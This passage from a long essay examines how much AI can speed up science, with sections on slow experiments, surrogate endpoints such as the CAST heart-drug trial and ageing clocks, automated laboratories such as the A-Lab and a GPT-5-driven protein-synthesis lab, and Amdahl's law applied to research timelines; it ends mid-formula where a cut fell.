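AI could still plausibly narrow research. Bisht and colleagues describe the search for solid materials that could replace the liquid in batteries. A program can readily optimise how well a candidate conducts ions. It is much harder to quantify whether a factory could make the material cheaply, so projects built around AI may neglect that question. Over time, the well-studied areas would gain still more data and the others would fall further behind.

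### Measuring what is missing

Some of the missing data already exist. In *We Still Haven't Found What We're Looking For*, Walters writes that drug companies hold thousands of protein-ligand structures that they keep unpublished to protect their intellectual property. Companies could train a shared model on these structures without revealing them to each other. Bisht and colleagues propose a public register in which AI systems would record every hypothesis before testing it, so that the failures would be available too. To capture tacit skills, they suggest filming laboratory work and having experienced researchers annotate the videos.

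Other gaps need new measurements. OpenBind, a British-based consortium, plans to measure many protein–ligand structures to train AI models. Škrinjar and colleagues found some support for this approach. The models did better on unfamiliar cases when the ligand belonged to a group with more than 100 similar examples in the training data, because biologists had measured those molecules in many different pockets. Boltz-2's lack of improvement suggests that the choice of structures matters as well as the number. Škrinjar and colleagues think the models will probably need better designs too.

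Between 2000 and 2015, the US National Institutes of Health funded the Protein Structure Initiative, in which laboratories deliberately determined the structures of many proteins that were unlike any with a known structure. They added several thousand structures to the archive on which AlphaFold later trained, though nobody has isolated how much these contributed to its accuracy.

The discovery of the antibiotic halicin, which Kohli describes as the result of a search that took hours, gives more direct evidence. Before that search, the team at MIT had tested 2,335 molecules on the bacterium *E. coli* to create training data, and about 5 per cent stopped it from growing. The team trained a network on the results and used it to rank thousands of other molecules. Of the 99 top-ranked molecules they tested, 51 stopped the bacteria from growing, compared with 2 of 63 from the bottom of the list.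 One of the 51 was halicin, a former diabetes drug candidate that looks quite unlike conventional antibiotics. The growth test gives a result overnight, which made it practical to collect a training set for this single purpose.

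## Which experiments run at nature's pace, and which can be shortened?

The growth test behind halicin gives a result overnight because *E. coli* can divide about every 20 minutes. One cell becomes a billion after 30 doublings, which takes ten hours. The bacterium that causes tuberculosis divides roughly once every 20 hours, so the same 30 doublings take 25 days. A laboratory can run more tests at once by buying more dishes and incubators, but nobody knows how to make this bacterium grow as fast as *E. coli*.

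Amodei, in *Machines of Loving Grace*, gives rough ranges for biology. Work with cultured cells can take days or weeks, animal experiments take months or more, and experiments on people often take years, or decades if the outcome is a long-term one. Some typical figures are:

| Experiment | Typical duration | What mostly sets it |
|---|---|---|
| Growing *E. coli* | Overnight | Cell division |
| Growing tuberculosis bacteria | 3 to 6 weeks | Cell division |
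| Measuring how long mice live | About 3 years | Ageing |
| Phase 1 drug trial (is it safe, and at what dose?) | Several months | Giving the drug and watching for side effects |
| Phase 2 (does it seem to work?) | Several months to 2 years | The disease and recruitment |
| Phase 3 (does it work in a large group?) | 1 to 4 years | The disease and recruitment |
| Large Hadron Collider, from approval to first beam | 14 years | Construction |

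The drug trial durations are public figures from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which approves medicines. They don't include the gaps between phases.

Researchers can sometimes skip part of a slow process. In 2009, a US government programme that tests drugs on mice reported that rapamycin extended their lives even though treatment began at 600 days of age. Starting with old mice saves well over a year, but it can't show what the drug does to young ones.

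Equipment causes a different kind of delay. The collider took 14 years to build, which more money or better engineering could have shortened. DeBardeleben points out that scientists who have waited for time at a facility may then have to prepare a specimen and pass a safety review before they can measure anything. Some observations depend on events that nobody can schedule. Physicists have detected neutrinos from only one exploding star, in 1987, and the next one close enough to detect may be decades away.

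Handling, such as moving liquids between dishes, is the easiest part to speed up, and robots already do much of it in some laboratories.

### Waiting for patients and waiting for permission

The Covid vaccine from Pfizer and BioNTech shows how physical and administrative delays combine. Its main trial began in late July 2020, and the FDA authorised the vaccine in December. Volunteers received two doses three weeks apart, and the investigators counted infections from a week after the second dose, so each volunteer's first four weeks provided no evidence about full protection. The investigators then had to wait for enough people to catch the virus. They based their main result on 170 cases, 162 of them in the placebo group, among more than 40,000 volunteers. With half as many volunteers and the same infection rate, they would have waited about twice as long for those cases.

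The FDA's review took only three weeks, but the agency had also asked for at least two months of safety data after the second dose for half of the volunteers. This requirement was administrative, since officials could have dropped it, but they imposed it because some side effects take weeks to appear. Amodei thinks regulators should arguably have approved such vaccines in about two months instead of nine. Two months would have left time to give both doses and count infections for a few weeks, but very little time to find late side effects.

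Amodei accepts that bureaucracy slows trials, but attributes much of the delay to drugs that barely work. A standard rule of thumb for the number of patients needed in each group supports him:

n ≈ 16 p(1 − p) / d²,

where p is the average recovery rate across the two groups and d is the difference between them. This gives the trial about an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. If a drug raises recovery from 50 to 60 per cent, the trial needs about 400 patients in each group. If it raises recovery from 50 to 90 per cent, 21 are enough. Hospitals that recruit 20 patients a month would need more than three years for the first trial and about two months for the second.

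A better drug can therefore make recruitment much faster, but it doesn't remove the time each patient takes to respond.

AI could also make it harder to recruit patients for trials. Tomašev and colleagues note that trials often run late or end early because too few patients join or stay. If AI systems design treatments for ever more specific groups, each trial will have fewer suitable patients.

### Side by side, hotter or smaller

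Running experiments in parallel can replace waiting when failures happen at random. A company that runs 1,000 hard drives for six weeks collects about a million hours of use, as much as one drive would in 114 years. If a drive is equally likely to fail at any age, this is enough to estimate the failure rate well. But if the bearings wear out in the fifth year, a six-week test won't detect it, however many drives it includes.

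Heat can bring such failures forward. Many chemical reactions follow a formula named after the chemist Svante Arrhenius:

rate = A exp(−E / kT),

where A is a constant for the reaction, E is its activation energy (the energy barrier that molecules have to cross), k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the absolute temperature. Raising the temperature from T₁ to T₂ therefore speeds up the reaction by a factor of

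exp[(E/k)(1/T₁ − 1/T₂)].

Suppose a plastic seal has to last ten years at 25 °C, and the reaction that makes it brittle has an activation energy of 0.7 eV. At 85 °C the reaction runs about 96 times faster, so a 38-day test represents ten years. If the activation energy is really 0.5 eV, the reaction runs only 26 times faster, and the same test represents less than three years.

Engineers can estimate the activation energy by testing seals at several high temperatures, but they still have to assume that the same reaction destroys the seal at 85 °C and at 25 °C. Corrosion tests show how such an assumption can fail. Manufacturers often spray coated metal with salt water for days or weeks instead of leaving it outdoors for years. Zinc coatings form a protective layer outdoors as they dry between showers, but can't in a constant spray. The test can make zinc look worse than a coating it would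 outlast outdoors.

Test conditions that are merely simpler than real use can also mislead. Laboratories usually drain batteries at a constant current, but a car's demand for power rises and falls. *Dynamic cycling enhances battery lifetime* reports that batteries last substantially longer under realistic driving patterns than at constant current.

Some processes run much faster in a smaller sample. The time a substance takes to spread through still water or a gel grows with the square of the distance, so a typical small molecule takes more than a day to spread one centimetre but about 17 minutes to spread one millimetre. *Think Twice* suggests that experimenters could save time by working on a smaller scale. This works for diffusion and heating, but a cell in a tiny chamber doesn't divide any faster.

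Organoids have the same limitation. They let researchers test drugs on human tissue without recruiting patients, as in the liver study with Co-Scientist, but human cells tend to mature at their natural pace even in a dish. In 2021, Aaron Gordon and colleagues found that brain organoids needed 250 to 300 days to reach a stage resembling a newborn's brain.

Using a short-lived animal saves time. The worm *C. elegans* lives for two or three weeks, and in 1993 Cynthia Kenyon and colleagues doubled its lifespan by changing one gene. But changes to related genes in mice have extended life much less, so worms are better for finding candidates than for predicting how well a treatment will work in mammals.

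### Predicting a battery's life from its first days

If a slow process leaves early traces, researchers can stop the experiment and predict how it would have ended. Severson, Attia and colleagues (2019) did this for lithium-ion batteries in *Data-driven prediction of battery cycle life before capacity degradation*. They charged and discharged 124 batteries until they wore out, which took between 150 and 2,300 cycles. They then trained models to predict each battery's life from its first 100 cycles, with an average error of 9.1 per cent. After 100 cycles the typical battery had not lost any capacity, but its voltage during discharge had already begun to change.

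In *Closed-loop optimization of fast-charging protocols for batteries with machine learning*, Attia, Grover and colleagues (2020) used a predictor of this kind to look for the least damaging way to charge a battery in ten minutes. They had 224 candidate protocols, each a different sequence of currents, and a machine that tested 48 batteries at once. Running three batteries on each protocol until they wore out would have taken 14 batches of about 40 days each, or about 560 days.

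They stopped testing each battery after 100 cycles instead, which took four days, and predicted how long it would have lasted. An algorithm then chose protocols for the next 48 batteries, favouring those whose predicted battery life was long or still uncertain. After four rounds, or 16 days, the team had its answer without having tried 117 of the 224 protocols. Stopping early made each batch ten times shorter, and choosing protocols well reduced the number of batches by a factor of 3.5. Together, these account for the 35-fold saving.

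Random search is a fairer comparison than testing every protocol three times, which few researchers would do. In an analysis of nine protocols, random search without early prediction needed about 7,700 hours of battery testing to find a good one. The full system needed about 500 hours, a 15-fold reduction.

The 16 days also leave out the slow experiments that the method depended on. Attia and colleagues trained their predictor on 41 batteries that had already run to failure. To check the results, they ran another 45 to failure, five on each of the nine protocols. The predictor overestimated how long these would last, probably because they had been in storage longer than the training batteries. But the system's ranking of the protocols had a correlation of 0.83 with the ranking by measured lifetime, equivalent to ordering 33 of the 36 possible pairs correctly. Its three top-ranked protocols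 lasted 895 cycles on average, compared with 728 for four protocols based on earlier publications.

The three favoured protocols kept the current nearly constant, whereas most published protocols reduce it as the battery fills. The shortcut therefore led to protocols that a reader of the literature would probably have missed.

The batteries were already wearing out fast, because they were charged in ten minutes and the manufacturer designed them to charge in 17. According to *Bayesian hierarchical modelling for battery lifetime early prediction* (2022), the batteries from the two studies lasted 26 days on average. A car battery ages over years, partly while standing unused, and rapid charging does not speed up that part of the ageing.

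Predictors like this one may not work for other batteries. *Cycle Life Prediction for Lithium-ion Batteries* (2024) points out that the 124 batteries came from a single production batch and that the team tested them all at the same temperature. *HyBattNet* (2025) reports that a model trained on one set of batteries and tested on another, without retraining, did worse than always guessing the average. In *World Model for Battery Degradation Prediction Under Non-Stationary Aging* (2026), every method had larger errors on a battery that lost a tenth of its capacity in 100 cycles, while the fastest-ageing battery in the training data took 214 cycles to lose that much.

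One response is to train on many kinds of battery, as *Pretrained battery transformer (PBT)* (2025) does. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues provide the best evidence that predictions can carry over to new designs, in *Discovery Learning accelerates battery design evaluation* (2025). They trained only on public data from small cylindrical batteries and tested on 123 flat ones, in eight designs, with at least 20 times the capacity. They first fitted a physical model to each battery's early behaviour to get quantities they could compare across designs. Using 50 cycles from about half the batteries, they predicted cycle life with an average error of 7.2 per cent. They estimate that this would cut testing from 1,333 days to 33.

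Zhang and colleagues counted a battery as worn out at 90 per cent of its original capacity, while Attia and colleagues used 80 per cent. The later stage can be harder to predict because batteries sometimes decline slowly and then fail quickly. TechSpot reports that Farasis Energy, which supplied the batteries, funded the work and employs three of the researchers. The 7.2 per cent figure also depends on slow experiments, because Zhang and colleagues could calculate it only for batteries whose lifetimes they knew. The test data came from five years of development and validation in industry.

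### Healthier heartbeats and more deaths

In medicine, a surrogate endpoint is an early measurement used in place of the slower outcome that matters. After a heart attack, patients with frequent extra heartbeats are more likely to die suddenly. These beats can turn into a chaotic rhythm that stops the heart from pumping, so doctors had good reason to think that suppressing them would save lives. In the 1980s they prescribed drugs to suppress them. A portable recorder can quickly show whether such a drug works on the beats, but finding out whether it prevents deaths takes a large trial.

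The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) tested whether drugs that reduce extra heartbeats also prevent deaths. According to its *Preliminary report* (1989), 2,309 patients first took one of three drugs. The investigators then randomly gave either a drug or a placebo to the 1,727 whose extra beats had decreased enough. Over an average of ten months, 7.7 per cent of those taking encainide or flecainide died, compared with 3.0 per cent of those taking a placebo, and the investigators stopped giving both drugs. Journal Watch (1991) reports a final count of 63 deaths among 755 patients on these drugs and 26 among 743 on placebo.

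The drugs had worked in every one of these patients, judged by the surrogate. But the link between extra beats and death came from observation, which Pearl calls "seeing", and the doctors needed to know the effect of intervening, which he calls "doing".

The statistician Ross Prentice set out a strict condition for a good surrogate in the same year:

P(outcome | surrogate, treatment) = P(outcome | surrogate).

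Once a doctor knows the surrogate measurement, knowing whether the patient had the treatment shouldn't change the predicted outcome. This condition fails if the treatment also affects the outcome in a way the surrogate doesn't capture. Encainide and flecainide slow the electrical signals in heart muscle, which can probably start a fatal rhythm where the muscle is damaged. Counting extra heartbeats, the surrogate in this case, would not reveal this danger.

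People usually take CAST to show that trials are better evidence than reasoning about mechanisms. *How to Assess the Epistemic Wrongness of Sponsorship Bias?* reports that the philosopher Bennett Holman instead blames the influence of drug companies and doesn't think the case shows that mechanistic evidence is inferior. Even if he is right, doctors learned how dangerous the drugs were from a trial that counted deaths.

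### How far does one validation carry?

Other surrogates have worked well. In the 1990s, researchers found that treatments that lowered the amount of HIV in patients' blood also reduced the number who later developed AIDS or died. The FDA then began to approve HIV drugs based on virus levels measured within a year. Virus levels remained a good surrogate for new drugs because those drugs also worked by stopping the virus from multiplying.

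A substitute measure validated for one type of drug can fail for another, as happened with cholesterol. Large trials had established that statins lower LDL cholesterol and prevent heart attacks. Torcetrapib, a drug that works differently, lowered LDL by about a quarter and raised HDL, the "good" cholesterol, by about 70 per cent. But in a trial of some 15,000 patients that ended in 2006, 93 people taking it died, compared with 59 in the control group. The drug also raised blood pressure, which cholesterol measurements could not detect.

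Someone therefore has to compare a shortcut with the slow outcome at least once, and the result is most reliable for new cases in which the same process links the two. Researchers can test a surrogate measure by checking across many trials whether the treatments that improve it most also improve the outcome most. In 2015 Vinay Prasad and colleagues collected 65 such comparisons of cancer surrogates with survival, and just over half found only a weak correlation.

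Failures don't automatically carry over to other conditions either. *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease* argues that doctors extended CAST's result to heart conditions the trial never covered. *Narrow therapeutic index drugs* describes a study that compared 236 patients who took flecainide for rhythm problems that begin above the ventricles with 154 patients from a specialist clinic, and found no significant difference in survival over six years. This is weaker evidence than CAST because the comparison wasn't randomized and a group this small could hide a moderate increase in deaths.

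### Ageing clocks

Ageing research would benefit most from a surrogate, because a trial that waits for healthy adults to die would take decades. Amodei guesses that the field's most important need may be biomarkers of ageing that stay reliable even when people try to improve their readings. The leading candidates are ageing clocks, which estimate a person's biological age from measurements such as the pattern of small chemical tags called methyl groups on their DNA.

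Steve Horvath's 2013 clock estimates a person's age from a weighted sum of the tags at 353 places in the genome. He trained and tested it on about 8,000 samples from many tissues, and its estimates were typically within 3.6 years of the person's actual age. But a clock that always gave a person's exact age would be no use in a trial, because its reading would be the same whether or not a treatment had slowed ageing. Researchers have therefore trained newer clocks, such as GrimAge, to predict how soon people will die. Others, such as DunedinPACE, estimate how fast a person is ageing.

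Supporters point out that these newer clocks predict death and disease better than age alone does. Calorie restriction and rapamycin, which make mice live longer, also slow clocks designed for mice. Sceptics reply that extra heartbeats predicted death too. They also question what the clocks measure, since a change in the mix of blood cells can by itself change a sample's estimated age. In 2023 Jesse Poganik and colleagues reported that patients' estimated age rose after emergency surgery and returned to normal within days. Supporters can interpret this as real, reversible ageing and sceptics as a passing response to stress.

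Epigenetic clocks can give different results for the same people. In a two-year trial called CALERIE, healthy adults tried to cut their calories by 25 per cent and managed about 12 per cent. According to DunedinPACE, they aged 2 to 3 per cent more slowly, but two other clocks, including GrimAge, showed no significant change. Nobody yet knows whether the participants will live longer, so the trial can't show which clock is right.

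No drug has been proven to slow ageing in people, so researchers can't check whether an epigenetic clock, which estimates ageing from chemical tags on DNA, responds correctly to one. Blood stored from old trials could shorten the wait. If a treatment for blood pressure or cholesterol reduced deaths over ten years, researchers could test whether clock readings in samples from the trial's first year predicted the benefit. A clock that passed would still need another test before researchers relied on it for a treatment that alters the DNA tags directly, because such a treatment could change the reading without extending life.

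## How much have automated laboratories sped up experiments?

An automated laboratory works much like the system that Attia and colleagues used to find a better way to charge batteries. Software proposes an experiment, such as a recipe for a solar-cell coating. Robots make the sample and instruments measure it. The software then updates a statistical model with the result and uses the model to choose the next recipe. Engineers call this a closed loop if nobody has to intervene between rounds, though people still set the goal, decide which settings the software may vary, and keep the machines supplied.

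### Choosing the next experiment

The usual way of choosing the next experiment is *Bayesian optimisation*. Suppose a laboratory wants to know which baking temperature, out of 600, 700, 800, 900 and 1,000 °C, turns the most powder into a particular crystal. So far it has tried 700 °C, which yielded 40 per cent, and 900 °C, which yielded 60 per cent.

Before any tests, the software assumed a yield of about 50 per cent at every temperature, give or take 20 points. It also assumed that nearby temperatures give similar yields, with a correlation of 0.61 for temperatures 100 °C apart. From these assumptions and the two results, it calculates a prediction and an uncertainty for each untested temperature. A common rule is to test the temperature with the highest value of

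score = prediction + 2 × uncertainty.

| Temperature | After two tests | Score | After three tests | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 600 °C | 43 ± 16 | 75 | 41 ± 16 | 73 |
| 800 °C | 50 ± 12 | 74 | 61 ± 11 | 83 |
| 1,000 °C | 57 ± 16 | 89 | Measured: 20 | |

The software therefore chooses 1,000 °C, where the predicted yield is highest and also quite uncertain. The measured yield is only 20 per cent. The steep drop from 900 °C suggests that the best temperature is below 900 °C, so the predicted yield at 800 °C rises and the laboratory tests that temperature next.

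With five temperatures, this is hardly better than trying them all. But a recipe with six settings and five possible values for each has 15,625 combinations, which is too many to try.

### Fewer experiments, or more per day

Automated laboratories can save time by reaching an answer with fewer experiments or by running more experiments per day. For example, if finding a good recipe takes 600 tests chosen at random and a laboratory runs 10 tests a day, the search takes 60 days. Software that needs only 100 tests cuts the search to 10 days, robots that run 100 tests a day cut it to 6 days, and using both cuts it to 1 day.

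The two savings don't always multiply. If each test takes a day, and the software needs the results of ten tests before it can choose the next ten, 100 tests take ten days however many robots there are. The 600 random tests don't depend on each other's results, so a laboratory with enough equipment could finish them in one day. In that case, choosing experiments well would use less material but take nine days longer.

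Adesiji, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Self-Driving Labs*, reviewed measurements of the first kind of saving. They use the acceleration factor,

AF = n(reference) / n(algorithm),

where each n is the number of experiments needed to reach the same result. Across 33 published comparisons, the median factor was 6, with a range from 1.3 to 100. To get an even chance of finding a recipe in the top 1 per cent, random sampling needs about 69 tests, because 0.99⁶⁹ ≈ 0.5. With a factor of 6, an algorithm would need about 12.

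Researchers physically ran both searches in only 7 of the 33 comparisons. In another 19, the algorithm mostly searched the results of earlier experiments, and the remaining 7 relied on computer models. The highest factor, 100, comes from a simulated search of a model built from experimental data. In that search, the algorithm needed 100 samples to match the result of 10,000 random samples.

The seven physical comparisons have a higher median, 18, but three of them come from one group. Two of those three come from the same experiment, a search for tough 3D-printed structures, scored in different ways. The algorithm needed 18 times fewer tests than a systematic grid to match the grid's best structure. When the researchers set the target at the algorithm's best structure, the factor rose to 56. Laboratories also have little reason to publish a comparison in which their algorithm did badly, so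 the median of 6 may be too high for a typical project.

Most of the comparisons use random sampling as the baseline, but few scientists choose their experiments at random. When the task was to find the best value of a single temperature, human experts took 13 or 14 trials and Bayesian optimisation took ten. A harder test compared the method with 50 expert chemists who were trying to improve the yield of a reaction with ten adjustable features. The chemists' yields were 15 per cent higher over the first five experiments, probably because they already knew a lot of chemistry, but the algorithm had overtaken them by the fifteenth. Within 50 experiments it found the best conditions in the dataset, which none of the chemists found.

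Scientific American's *The lab never sleeps. Can the science keep up?* (2026) reports that the drug company Recursion can run up to 2.2 million experiments a week on cells, using plates with 1,536 wells. How much can be learned from a week of experiments depends on what they measure and whether the measurements are right.

### Forty-one materials in 17 days

The A-Lab, at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory in California, shows how hard measurement can be. Its robots mix powders, heat them in furnaces and record how the products scatter X-rays. Software compares each pattern with the one expected from the target crystal to determine whether the recipe worked, and changes the recipe if it didn't. *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of inorganic materials* (Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues, 2023) reported that the A-Lab made 41 of 58 target materials in 17 days. The lab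 made two more with human help.

*Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis* (Leeman, Liu and colleagues, 2024) examined all 43 and concluded that none was new. About two thirds were probably known materials whose atoms are arranged at random instead of in the predicted order, the same problem that Cheetham and Seshadri found among GNoME's crystals. For others, a mixture of known compounds explained the X-ray pattern better than the target did. The software had identified a few materials correctly, but chemists had already reported them.

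X-ray patterns alone often can't settle such cases, because X-rays scatter from electrons. Two elements with similar numbers of electrons look almost the same, so the pattern may not show whether they are mixed or separate. Leeman and colleagues recommend ruling out every known compound that could plausibly have formed before claiming a new one. They add that many scientific societies require a separate measurement of a new material's composition.

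The paper's original title, *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of novel materials*, suggested that the materials were new to science. In 2026, Szymanski and colleagues published a correction explaining that they had meant new to the prediction software, "not necessarily new to science". They removed one compound that had been in the training data by mistake and re-analysed the X-ray patterns of the other 40 by hand. They confirmed 36 and found the other four inconclusive, and the journal had independent reviewers check the new analysis.

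By the corrected count, the A-Lab still made about two target materials a day, which is fast for this kind of chemistry. But this doesn't show how quickly it can discover materials, because nobody has shown that any of the 36 materials was unknown when the A-Lab made it. The robots took 17 days, and the corrected count appeared more than two years later.

Scientific American reports that the A-Lab now works about 100 times as fast as a human researcher, but doesn't explain how this was measured. The lab's researchers currently know only what goes into a reaction and what comes out, so they are installing a furnace that will monitor each reaction as it happens. When a rack jams or a sample spills at night, the robots can't always recover, so a graduate student gets an alert and tries to fix the problem remotely.

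### A drug for failing eyesight

FutureHouse, a research organisation in San Francisco, automated the reading and analysis instead of the bench work. Its system, Robin, combines several AI agents that search the literature, propose experiments and analyse the results. Ghareeb, Chang and colleagues (*Robin*, 2025) used it to look for a treatment for dry age-related macular degeneration, a leading cause of blindness. In this disease, cells at the back of the eye become worse at clearing away debris.

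Robin reviewed 151 papers and suggested looking for drugs that help these cells take up debris. After reviewing about 400 more, it proposed 30 existing drugs and ranked them. People tested the top five on cells in the laboratory, using fluorescent beads as debris, and one, Y-27632, worked. Robin analysed the results and proposed more drugs, and people tested ten of them. The best was ripasudil, a glaucoma drug approved in Japan that acts on the same enzyme as Y-27632.

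Robin's analysis found that cells given ripasudil took up 7.5 times as much as untreated cells. Human researchers analysed the same data and found that they took up only 1.75 times as much. Such analyses require judgement about which signals come from healthy single cells, and different choices can give different answers. The drug helped in both analyses, but the size of the effect is very uncertain.

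The comparison with untreated cells shows that the drug affected cells in a dish. No specialist searched alongside Robin, so the comparison doesn't show that Robin found the drug faster than a specialist would have. One of the papers Robin read had already reported that Y-27632 helps such cells take up more material. FutureHouse's own staff did the human check. Each test took about four hours, whereas a trial of whether ripasudil saves patients' sight would probably take years.

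### Cheaper protein without living cells

OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks automated the planning and most of the bench work for experiments on cell-free protein synthesis, in which the contents of broken-open bacteria make a protein in a small container. GPT-5, a 2025 language model, designed the mixtures (Smith, Wong and colleagues, *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*). Ginkgo's robots combined the ingredients, usually left them for about 20 hours, and measured how much of a fluorescent protein had formed. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026), the system tested more than 36,000 mixtures in six rounds.

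The cheapest mixture made protein for 422 dollars a gram, 40 per cent less than the 698 dollars of the best earlier recipe, which Olsen and colleagues published in 2025. It also yielded more protein, 3.04 grams per litre compared with 2.39. Smith and colleagues took the earlier recipe's figures from Olsen's paper and used the same ingredient prices where they could. They also retested their best mixtures by hand.

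It is unclear how much of the saving is due to GPT-5. The higher yield alone would have reduced the cost to about 551 dollars a gram. The rest of the saving came from a cheaper mixture. Bacterial extract and DNA made up more than 90 per cent of the earlier recipe's cost, and Ginkgo's standard protocol already used less of both, with 25 per cent extract instead of 30 and about 40 per cent less DNA. GPT-5 mainly chose the other ingredients.

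After the third round, people also improved the extract, switched to a different DNA design, and gave GPT-5 internet access, data analysis software, and Olsen's paper. Results jumped in the next round, but the experiment can't show which of these changes was responsible. GPT-5 did contribute good ideas. Before seeing Olsen's paper, it suggested several of the ingredients that made Olsen's recipe cheap. Only two of the 480 plates it designed in the main experiment had fundamental flaws.

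Six incubations of 20 hours add up to five days, so the chemistry accounts for little of the project's six months. The project doesn't provide an acceleration factor, because Smith and colleagues didn't report how well Bayesian optimisation or random search would have done with the same number of tests. When they tried one of the new mixtures on 12 other proteins, they could detect nine, and only six in amounts large enough to see with a standard method. All the researchers worked for one of the two companies, and OpenAI accepts that people still had to improve the protocols and handle the ingredients.

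### Language models and cheaper measurements

A language model can start with knowledge that a standard Bayesian optimiser lacks, as the 50 chemists did. In *A Physical Testbed for Self-Driving Laboratories* (2026), an automated system mixed dyes to match target colours, and a language model needed fewer rounds than Bayesian optimisation, though mixing dyes is a very simple task.

In *Compressing the Validation Bottleneck*, Hur and Lee (2026) describe a 2025 study of language-model agents that design experiments, which found that shuffling the results the agents received often didn't change what they chose next. Such an agent may choose well at first, based on what it has read, but learn nothing from the laboratory. Hur and Lee propose letting a language model suggest promising experiments while a statistical model learns from the results. *La Agente Óptima* (2026) reports benchmarks that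 support a similar combination, in which an agent runs established Bayesian optimisation software.

Hur and Lee also want to make each round less expensive. In their proposed laboratory for 3D-printed metals, a quick hardness test would often replace a slower test of how much pull the metal can take before it breaks. Software would estimate the strength from the hardness and order the slow test only when the estimate was too uncertain. Like a poor surrogate endpoint in medicine, hardness could be misleading, because a hidden pore weakens the metal without making its surface softer. Hur and Lee plan to compare the system with human experts, random search and ordinary Bayesian optimisation, but have no results yet.

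### What robots still can't do

Connor Coley, a chemical engineer at MIT who has built automated laboratories, calls today's best ones "fenced-in explorers". In *AI & the Discovery of Molecules through Autonomous Laboratories*, Coley (2026) writes that they work quickly and reliably only within a well-defined range of experiments. His team's robotic platform made drug molecules by AI-designed routes, but only within narrow limits. Powders stick, thick liquids are hard to handle, and written recipes omit details that a chemist would fill in without thinking. Some molecules take months or years to make. Even a reaction that works can give ambiguous results, as the A-Lab's did. Coley therefore wants to judge these laboratories by how much they speed up learning rather than by how many experiments they run per day.

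Cost is another limit. Google DeepMind, which is building its own automated laboratory, describes such facilities as expensive, early in development and suited to only some fields. Ginkgo's system at a US government laboratory in Washington state cost 47 million dollars. One smaller system, used to study the gut microbes of cattle, cost one million dollars and needs only one engineer and one microbiologist. Smith and colleagues report that materials cost more than staff in automated laboratories, so limiting the number of experiments still matters when robots do the work.

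The people building these laboratories expect them to become much more flexible. At a demonstration in February 2026, Ginkgo asked conference visitors to type experiments in plain language, and that afternoon its machines were running dozens of them at once. Jason Kelly, the company's chief executive, says the technology is roughly where self-driving taxis were five years ago. Gerbrand Ceder, who runs the A-Lab, argues that faster results also help scientists ask better questions, because those who wait three months for a result lose interest in the idea. Coley hopes that requesting a physical experiment will one day be as convenient as requesting a long simulation.

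Andrew Beam, the chief technology officer of Lila Sciences, which builds automated laboratories and AI for scientific reasoning, says that most Nobel-level discoveries are limited by intelligence, not throughput. His company claims to have developed an experimental cancer therapy for about 1 per cent of the cost of the leading effort, but nobody outside the company has confirmed this. Michael Witherell, who directs the laboratory that houses the A-Lab, says the A-Lab is meant to show that AI can "double the pace of science", a much smaller gain than the hundredfold speed reported for its robots.

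## How much faster could AI make scientific discovery?

A laboratory whose robots work a hundred times faster than a person may still only double the pace of science, because every project also includes work that the robots don't speed up. Gene Amdahl, a computer designer, made the same point about computers in 1967. The formula now known as Amdahl's law is

S = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s),

where p is the share of the original time spent on the part that gets faster, s is how many times faster that part becomes, and S is how many times faster the whole becomes.

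Take a ten-year project with four years of reading, planning and analysis, and six years of experiments that have to follow one another. If AI makes the thinking 100 times faster, p is 0.4 and s is 100, so

S = 1 / (0.6 + 0.004) ≈ 1.7.

The project now takes just over six years, and infinitely fast thinking would save only another two weeks. To do much better, the AI also has to reduce the time spent on experiments.

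| Change | Thinking (years) | Experiments (years) | Overall speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 6 | 1 |
| Thinking 100 times faster | 0.04 | 6 | 1.7 |
| The same, with half as many rounds of experiments | 0.04 | 3 | 3.3 |
| The same thinking, with experiments cut to 50 weeks | 0.04 | 0.96 | 10 |

Once thinking takes almost no time, halving the time spent on experiments almost doubles the overall speed. A tenfold gain requires fitting six years of experiments into less than one year.

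These figures depend on how the project divides its time. Blekhman considers a biomedical project that spends only 5 per cent of its time on reading and forming hypotheses. Doing this 100 times faster would make the whole project about 1.05 times as fast. *Between Spark and Silicon* (2026) applies the formula to chip design and finds that if writing a design takes a fifth of the time, writing it instantly would make the work only 1.25 times as fast. Both shares are illustrations rather than measurements, and an AI system that also designs experiments and analyses the results would speed up a larger share of the work.

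Some of the time a project spends on experiments goes to waiting for people. Blekhman describes Capable, a San Francisco start-up that says it can go from designing a drug with AI to having experimental data in 24 hours. Only one of the six parts of its platform designs drugs. To save time, the company built its own animal facility, got its protocols approved in advance and kept vets on standby. Other laboratories could copy this, but data collected within a day can't show a drug's longer-term effects.

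### What the formula leaves out

Amdahl's law describes a single project with a fixed plan, but science consists of many projects, and researchers can run more of them at once. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) contrasts Amdahl's law with computer scientist John Gustafson's 1988 observation that people can use extra computing power to do more work in the same time. If AI let a field run ten times as many of the projects in the example, each would still take about six years, but the field would get ten times as many results.

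Running more projects in parallel doesn't help when each discovery depends on the one before. A chain of ten such projects would take 60 years instead of 100.

AI could also help researchers choose better projects. If better choices raise the success rate from one project in ten to three in ten, the field makes three times as many discoveries without running experiments any faster. This could matter a great deal in medicine, where roughly nine in ten drugs that enter human trials never reach patients.

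New instruments can shorten the experiments themselves. The Human Genome Project, an effort to read all of a person's DNA, was scheduled to take fifteen years. According to the If Anyone Builds It website, it finished two years early, and researchers mapped most of the genome in the last two years, with better methods and equipment. Tomašev and colleagues note that the cost of reading a genome has since fallen by several orders of magnitude. If someone had used Amdahl's law early in the project and treated the speed of the machines as fixed, their forecast would have been far too pessimistic.

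### Better tests or more tests?

Drug companies can make and test compounds far faster than they could in 1950. Yet *When Quality Beats Quantity* (Scannell and Bosley, 2016) reports that the inflation-adjusted cost of research and development per new drug rose nearly a hundredfold between 1950 and 2010. Researchers call this trend Eroom's law, after Moore's law for computer chips, with "Moore" spelled backwards.

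Scannell and Bosley argue that small differences in how well a test predicts outcomes in patients can outweigh large differences in how many compounds it screens. In their model of drug discovery, a change of 0.1 in the correlation between a test's results and those outcomes can offset a tenfold change in the number of compounds screened.

A simplified calculation shows why. Suppose that the true value of compounds to patients follows a bell curve, as do their test scores, and that a company develops whichever of N compounds scores highest. The expected value of that compound, in standard deviations above the average, is

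ρ × m(N),

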